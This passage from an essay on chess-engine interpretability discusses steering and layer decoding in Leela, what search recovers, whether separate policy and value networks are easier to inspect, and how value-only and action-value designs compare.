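Steering may also help because puzzles reward aggressive moves. It solved 34.4% of the general puzzles whose correct move had never ranked first at any layer, so there was no early solution to recover. The team checked whether the concepts were just labels for captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that separated these types better tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. However, the concept for the opponent's threats steered better than this relationship would predict, and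 by a larger margin than any other concept. A preference for certain types of move therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

Steering also worked when applied much earlier in the network. Favouring attacks on the opponent's king after layer 2 gave a solve rate of 92.1%. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. The early change seems to have weakened the later shift rather than produced a stronger solution.

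These experiments support the explanation that safe play displaces the solution, but they don't identify which parts of the network cause this. The steering and patching results also come from only one network. The team found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks but didn't repeat the causal tests on those networks.

### The value between the layers

Sandmann and colleagues applied layer-by-layer decoding only to the policy. They give the steering results as solve rates, which depend on the policy alone, and don't appear to report how steering affected the value. They also built a version of Leela that took its policy from layer 13, but its value head still used the final layer.

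The same method would work for the value head. In puzzle 58Ib0, the predicted chance of a win might have been high after layer 12 and then fallen along with the sacrifice's probability, which would suggest a change in the trunk that affects both outputs. Or it might have been low throughout, which would mean the early solution affected the policy head's output but never the value head's. The final prediction of 20.0% is consistent with both possibilities.

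Steering allows a second test with almost no extra computation, because a change after layer 13 reaches both the policy and value heads. If steering raised both the correct move's probability and the win prediction for the puzzle position, the same shift towards safe play would probably be lowering both. If steering changed only the policy, the low win prediction would need another explanation.

### What the search recovers

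Sandmann and colleagues tested whether search had caused the final policy's errors in these puzzles. They ran the search from Leela's self-play training on every puzzle, with the original settings and random noise. In the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of them. If these positions had come up in training, the policy would have had the right target. The researchers conclude that the errors come from what the network learned, and that a tendency suited to common positions carries over to rare ones.

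Because the search chose the moves in Leela's training games, the value should match an expansion under the search policy. With 93.1% of the probability on a move that leads to a 75.6% chance of winning, that expansion would be about 70%. (This is approximate because it multiplies two averages.) The value head's 21.6% is close to what the raw policy would achieve and far below what the whole program would. The value and policy therefore agree on the puzzle position mostly because both are wrong about it.

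The policy after layer 13 was closer to the search's target than the final policy was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. Part of that contrast arises because the team classified puzzles as solved or forgotten by the final policy's top move. Still, the contrast shows that the final layer isn't simply harmful, and there were almost three times as many solved puzzles as forgotten ones.

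The team also ran the engine with its normal playing settings, once with the final policy and once with the policy from layer 13. These are the shares of puzzles in which it played the correct move:

| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten, final policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, final policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
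| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

Search corrects most of the mistakes because it evaluates the position after the winning move. In puzzle 58Ib0, suppose the search has visited each of the two main moves once and c is 1. The king move then scores −0.90 + 0.37 = −0.53, and the sacrifice scores 0.99 + 0.22 = 1.21. From then on, the policy's preference for the king move makes almost no difference.

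The correction fails if the value after the winning move is also wrong. The training search missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, and Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search rarely visited it.

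## Would separate networks be easier to inspect?

In puzzle 58Ib0, a single change in Leela's shared trunk could have caused both the policy's error and the value head's. If Leela used separate networks for the policy and value, a change inside one network could affect only that network's output, and a researcher could look for the cause of each error in the network that made it.

The argument for separate networks has three premises and a conclusion:

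1. A combined network calculates the policy and the value with shared parameters.
2. A researcher can't assign what they find in shared parameters to one output or the other.
3. Separate networks share no parameters.
4. Therefore, if the policy and the value have separate networks, a researcher can inspect each one alone.

Published work on separating the policy and value outputs tends to concern performance rather than transparency. Hsu and a co-author at Kansas State University, for example, treat separation as a matter of degree and ask whether more separation helps a program generalise.

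Combined networks share most of their parameters, while fully separate networks share none. PPG and DNA fall in between, because they use two networks but also train the policy network to predict the value.

Researchers can still work out which outputs a feature affects when the policy and value share parameters. Gradients and activation patching measure the feature's effect on each output, so they can show whether it matters to the policy, the value, both or neither. The heads' weights can also help. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* analyses the weights of the two heads in Leela Zero, the open-source Go program that Leela's developers adapted for chess. These weights were enough to distinguish information about the probability of passing, which the network stores along the top edge of the board, from information about the value, which it stores in checkerboard patterns.

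Working out whether a feature affects the policy output, the value output or both does take extra work, and few studies have done it. But when a feature affects both, "both" is the correct answer, and giving each output its own network wouldn't change that.

The conclusion also assumes that understanding the policy would explain the program's choice. A commenter on the online post *is alphago actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* points out that the policy in AlphaGo's successors learns which moves are worth exploring in a search, not which moves are good. The search then chooses a move using both the policy and value outputs. Someone who fully understood a separate policy network would still need the value network to explain a move.

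### Four kinds of separation

The word "separate" can describe four different things:

- **Outputs:** the program gives the policy and the value as distinct numbers.
- **Parameters:** no weight helps to calculate both.
- **Computation:** the two outputs depend on different features, so an explanation of one isn't also an explanation of the other.
- **Training signal:** neither output's target depends on the other output.

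| Design | Outputs | Parameters | Computation | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined network, trained as in AlphaGo Zero | Separate | Shared, except in the heads | Depends on what the network learns | Linked |
| Two networks, trained by the same self-play | Separate | Separate | Depends on what the networks learn | Linked |
| Imitation policy and value network in the first AlphaGo | Separate | Separate | Depends on what the networks learn | Linked in one direction |

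Splitting a combined network into two guarantees only that the policy and value no longer share parameters. Their outputs were already separate, and their training signals stay linked through the search and the self-play games. In the first AlphaGo, the value network's training depended on the imitation policy, but not the other way round.

Separate policy and value networks can learn the same features because their training targets are linked. If a player can capture an undefended queen, the search will give that move most of its visits, and the player will usually win. Both networks have to detect the undefended queen, the policy network to predict the visits and the value network to predict the result. A researcher would then have to find and explain two queen detectors instead of one.

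### A copied network and a divided trunk

Making two copies of a trained combined network, then deleting the value head from one and the policy head from the other, produces two networks with no shared parameters. For AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, this would raise the total from about 22.9 million weights to 45.4 million.

The copies give exactly the same outputs as the original in every position, and their trunks contain the same features. A researcher who couldn't understand the original trunk would have the same trouble with both copies. Separating the parameters is therefore not enough to make a network easier to understand.

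Copying a combined network after training, with one copy for the policy and one for the value, lets a researcher edit a feature in the policy's copy with certainty that the value won't change. People might expect this benefit only from networks trained separately, but a combined network can provide it too if the researcher runs both copies. So if networks that were separate from the start are easier to understand, it must be because of what they learn, not just because they don't share weights.

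A combined network can keep its policy and value computations separate. For example, each layer of the trunk could have 256 filters, with the policy head reading only the first 128 and the value head reading only the other 128. If the weights between the two halves are zero in every layer, the trunk is effectively two networks side by side, and a researcher can assign every feature to one output.

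If only the last layer were divided in this way, the heads would use entirely different features, but both halves could still depend on something computed in earlier layers, which we would miss by looking only at the heads. The division might also follow directions that combine many filters, and then no list of filters would reveal it.

Trained trunks probably fall somewhere between complete overlap and complete division. Measuring how much overlap there is requires recording both outputs.

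### The advantage of a shared trunk

A combined network makes it easier to compare the policy with the value than separate networks do. Both heads read the same activations, so a researcher can change those activations once and see the effect on both outputs in the same run. If adding a direction for "the king is exposed" raises the probability of a defensive move and lowers the value, the researcher knows that the same direction did both.

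With two separately trained networks, the researcher first has to find the corresponding direction in each. The order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rearranging the next layer's weights to match leaves every output unchanged. Filter 37 in the policy network therefore has no particular relation to filter 37 in the value network. The same concept may also be spread over several filters in one network and concentrated in a single filter in the other.

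One way to match the networks is to train a probe for the same concept in each. Another is to run both on many positions and fit a formula that predicts one network's activations from the other's. Either method can find the wrong direction. Suppose a step along the true direction for king safety in the value network would change the value by 0.10, but the matched direction is 60 degrees away from it. If the rest of the matched direction has no effect, the same step along it will change the value by 0.10 × cos 60°, or 0.05. Because of this matching error, the researcher might conclude that the value depends less on king safety than it does.

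In Leela, steering the shared trunk affects both the policy and value heads, so it would be simple to test whether the shift towards safe play lowers the win prediction in puzzle 58Ib0. With two networks, a negative result could mean either that the value network has no such shift or that the researcher steered it in the wrong direction.

The advantage of a shared trunk has limits. Researchers still need a common scale to compare the changes in the policy and value outputs. A direction can also mix two unrelated features, one that matters to the policy and one that matters to the value, so changing it would wrongly suggest a common cause. This is especially likely when researchers replace everything the network stores for a chess square, so the shared trunk helps most when they change something narrower.

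One argument for separate networks is that training a policy network alone doesn't reinforce features that only help to predict the result, so the network might contain fewer features to sort through. Experiments can test whether this happens.

### What separate networks learned in video games

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO, PPG and a variant of PPG on the 16 Procgen games, both with a shared trunk and with separate networks. They then estimated what information was in the layers feeding each output.

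Their measure is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a program plays two equally common levels and its activations always reveal which one, they carry 1 bit of information about the level. If the activations are equally likely in both levels, they carry none.

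For PPO, these are the changes compared with a shared trunk:

| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| The current training level | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward (the value) | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The networks did specialise. The policy network held more information about actions and less about the level, and the value network held the opposite.

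Garcin and colleagues explain why with an imaginary assembly line, where a program accepts or rejects one part at a time. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but predicting future reward requires the number of parts left. If each correct decision earns 1 point and three parts remain, the value under perfect play is 3 whether the current part is good or defective. Features that record only what one task requires therefore can't support the other.

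Information about future reward doesn't fit this division, because it rose in the policy network too. To find out why, the team compared the amount in the policy network with the amount available in the images the program had encountered. The layers feeding the policy kept 89.3% of the available information in the shared version and 90.1% in the separate version, a difference well within the margin of error. The images, however, contained more information about future reward. The value network had influenced the policy's training through the advantage, and therefore which situations the program reached.

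Removing the shared parameters therefore left the policy network with about the same percentage of the value information. The percentages are rough, because the method sometimes underestimates what the images contain and the team capped them at 100%. Like a probe, the measure shows only that the information is present, not whether the policy uses it.

Another result shows why inspecting one network alone can mislead. The team gave the value network an extra objective that made its activations reflect differences in value, and left the policy network's objective unchanged. The policy network then retained 60.4% of the available level information, up from 52.3%. A researcher with access only to the policy network would see this effect but could not find its cause.

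PPO also scored higher with separate networks in these experiments, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had found that separation made it far worse on the same set of games. The training settings may explain the disagreement, since Garcin and colleagues gave the separate value network nine passes over each batch of data and the policy network one.

Chess and Go policies might specialise less than Procgen policies. A Procgen policy can often act on what is directly in front of the player, while the best chess move depends on who stands better several moves later. AlphaZero's policy also learns from a search that compares the values of those later positions. A separate policy network for chess would probably need much of the same information as a value network, although nobody seems to have measured this.

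A limited search found no study that used probes, patching or similar methods to compare separate and combined networks in a board game. Such a study could train both designs on the same games, as DeepMind did in 2017, then remove features one at a time and record how the policy and value outputs change. If separation makes networks simpler, the separate policy network should lack many features that the combined trunk uses only to estimate value. The two designs would need to play at similar strength, because a weaker network may look simpler just because it has learned less.

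### Choosing by value alone

A third design has no policy and chooses moves by evaluating positions. In *Policy head / Value head* (Lyashuk, 2018), an online discussion about Leela, one reply describes a value network alone as "kind of enough", because a program can imitate a policy by evaluating the position after every legal move. A policy output saves time, since choosing by value in Go can take 361 runs of the network (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Eric Jang*).

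Stockfish chooses moves with a large alpha-beta search, which follows lines of play, evaluates the positions at the end and scores each move as if both sides then play their best options. If the opponent's replies to move A lead to evaluations of +0.5 and −0.2, and the replies to move B lead to +0.3 and +0.1, then A is worth −0.2 and B is worth +0.1, so the program plays B. If the search has already scored B at +0.1 when it reaches the reply worth −0.2, it can skip any remaining replies to A, because they could only lower A's score.

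The program's choice is easy to explain if we take its evaluations as given. It chose B because best play after B leads to a better position than best play after A. The evaluations themselves are harder to explain.

Until 2020, people could also read Stockfish's evaluation, which its developers had written by hand using concepts such as piece activity. Version 12 made a small neural network, NNUE, the main evaluation, and the developers removed the handwritten one in 2023. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, no newer interpretable evaluation exists.

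*Chess AI* (2021) describes that network as having four layers. Its inputs encode where the pieces stand relative to the kings, and its output is a single number. The developers trained it to predict what the handwritten evaluation would give after a moderately deep search, so the number summarises many lines of play without showing any of them. The design is strong. *PAWN* (2026) reports a rating of 3,692 for Stockfish 18 and an estimated 2,747 for the original version.

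Stockfish also has something like a policy outside its network. Sadmine, Husna and Müller note in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* that its search uses forward pruning and reductions, which are rules for skipping some moves and examining others less deeply. Like Leela's policy, these rules affect how much of the search each move gets. If Stockfish misses a winning move, the cause may be a wrong evaluation or a rule that cut the line short. However, people wrote the rules and can check which one applied.

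Sadmine and colleagues also compared the moves that the two engines' networks favour in endgames with three to five pieces. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. They call Stockfish's moves its "policy", although its network only evaluates positions. They describe both networks' internals as hard for people to understand and don't suggest that either design is clearer.

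Even a readable evaluation function can give inconsistent results. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests Leela and two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural evaluation and one with a handwritten evaluation, on pairs of positions that should receive the same evaluation, such as a position and its mirror image. It reports failures for both versions of Stockfish. These checks don't require access to a program's internals, so they work equally well on separate, combined and value-only networks.

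### Three networks trained for the same task

Ruoss and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of choosing directly and choosing by assessment. They trained networks of the same design, with 9 million parameters, on Stockfish 16's analysis of human games. Each network learned a different target:

- The policy network learned to predict Stockfish's best move.
- The state-value network learned to predict the chance of winning from a position. It plays by comparing the positions after each legal move.
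- The action-value network takes a position and a move together, and learned to predict the chance of winning after that move. To play, it picks the move with the highest prediction.

They then played the three against each other. In each column below, the policy network's rating is set at 0:

| Network | Runs per move | Elo, trained on the same games | Elo, trained on the same number of examples |
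|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State-value | About 30 | +257 | +264 |
| Action-value | About 30 | +492 | +252 |

The same games provide about 30 times as many action values as state values, because every legal move has its own action value. When Ruoss and colleagues trained each network on 40 million examples, the networks that predicted action values and state values were about equally strong. Both still beat the policy network by more than 250 Elo points, an expected score of about 81%.

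The policy network's training target may explain much of this gap. If three moves have winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%, the target records only that the first is best. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full set of move probabilities would largely close the gap. AlphaZero's policy already learns from such a set, so the result doesn't show that policies are inherently worse than values.

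The action-value network is attractive to someone inspecting the program because it predicts the chance of winning for each move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. There is no separate policy output that could contradict these predictions, as Leela's policy contradicted its values in the queen ending.

The list of move values doesn't show how the network calculated them. The largest action-value network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles without any search, so anything it calculates about future moves is calculated inside the network as it assesses each move. Finding out how would require the same patching and probing that researchers have used on Leela's policy.

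Assessments also don't always determine which move the program plays. The networks sort winning chances into 128 ranges, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and every forced checkmate counts as 100% in the training data. In one game, moving a knight to h6 led to checkmate in three moves, and moving a knight to d6 led to checkmate in five. Both moves fell into the top range, and the program played the slower one. It might switch between winning plans from move to move and never finish the game.

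Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by adding a rule. When the five best moves all have a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish confirms it, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Another rule sets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would repeat the position for a third time, because the network's input doesn't include earlier moves. In these cases the reason for a move is outside the network, though it's easy to find.

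The assessments can also disagree from one position to the next. In a game against a human, the largest network strongly favoured capturing on b4 with Black's rook and rated Black's position as better. Stockfish chose a different move and rated White's position as better, and the chess masters who analysed the game agreed with Stockfish. One move later, the network's assessment reversed and matched Stockfish's.
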